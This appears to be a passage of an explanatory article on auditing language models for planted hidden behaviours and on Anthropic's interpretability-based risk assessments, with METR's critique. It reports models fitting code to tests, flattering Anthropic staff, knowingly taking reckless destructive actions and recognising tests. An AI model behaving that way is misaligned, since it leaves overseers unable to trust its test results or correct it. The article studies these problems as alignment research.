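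The best tools worked partly because they drew samples from the model's training distribution. The text completion tool gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format, and a model trained on invented documents may produce something like one of them. This tool succeeded in over 80% of audits of such models. Another model had a planted tendency to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a tool made it write the user's side of the conversation, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor investigated further. Both methods recover facts about the training data using only the model's outputs.

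Tools that used model internals helped only on the easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average for models given the harsher training.

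Internals can still help in a single case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because it turned up features concerning AI governance and criticism of government, which hinted at untested contexts to try, and the agent went on to ask about those subjects. But two of the tools that needed only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

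A steering vector meant to make the model honest had the worst result. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent spent its time on false leads. A vector that increases confessions doesn't necessarily increase true ones. In other cases, the tool worked but the agent failed. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

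The benchmark makes auditing easier in some respects. The agent knows that a hidden behaviour exists and has ten guesses, and the benchmark includes no clean models to test for false positives. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so behaviours that emerge gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find from internals than these planted ones.

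### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic uses interpretability in its published safety assessments of its Claude models. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it listed an exploratory interpretability investigation among its reasons to think that the model couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment, the tests of whether it behaves as intended.

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The outputs already showed the actions, but the internal evidence helps to distinguish mistakes from knowing violations, which may need different remedies. As with a truth probe, though, a representation that is active during a transgressive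 action may reflect how people describe such actions in text. Further tests would be needed to show that it affects what the model does.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in Claude Mythos 5.2. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each record from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

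If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use, and repeating the tests won't reveal the problem. Internal evidence helps here because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the terms of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, the scores mainly support an associational claim. An interventional test would suppress the representation of being tested and measure whether the model then behaves worse.

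Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment that appears in all contexts is very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, Anthropic's training processes and its alignment assessment. It argues that unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts has low expected harm, but acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations left it less certain. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) kept that rating.

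METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed these assessments. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with the report on Opus 4.6, mainly over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness may weaken it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

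Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic is right about the risk being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.
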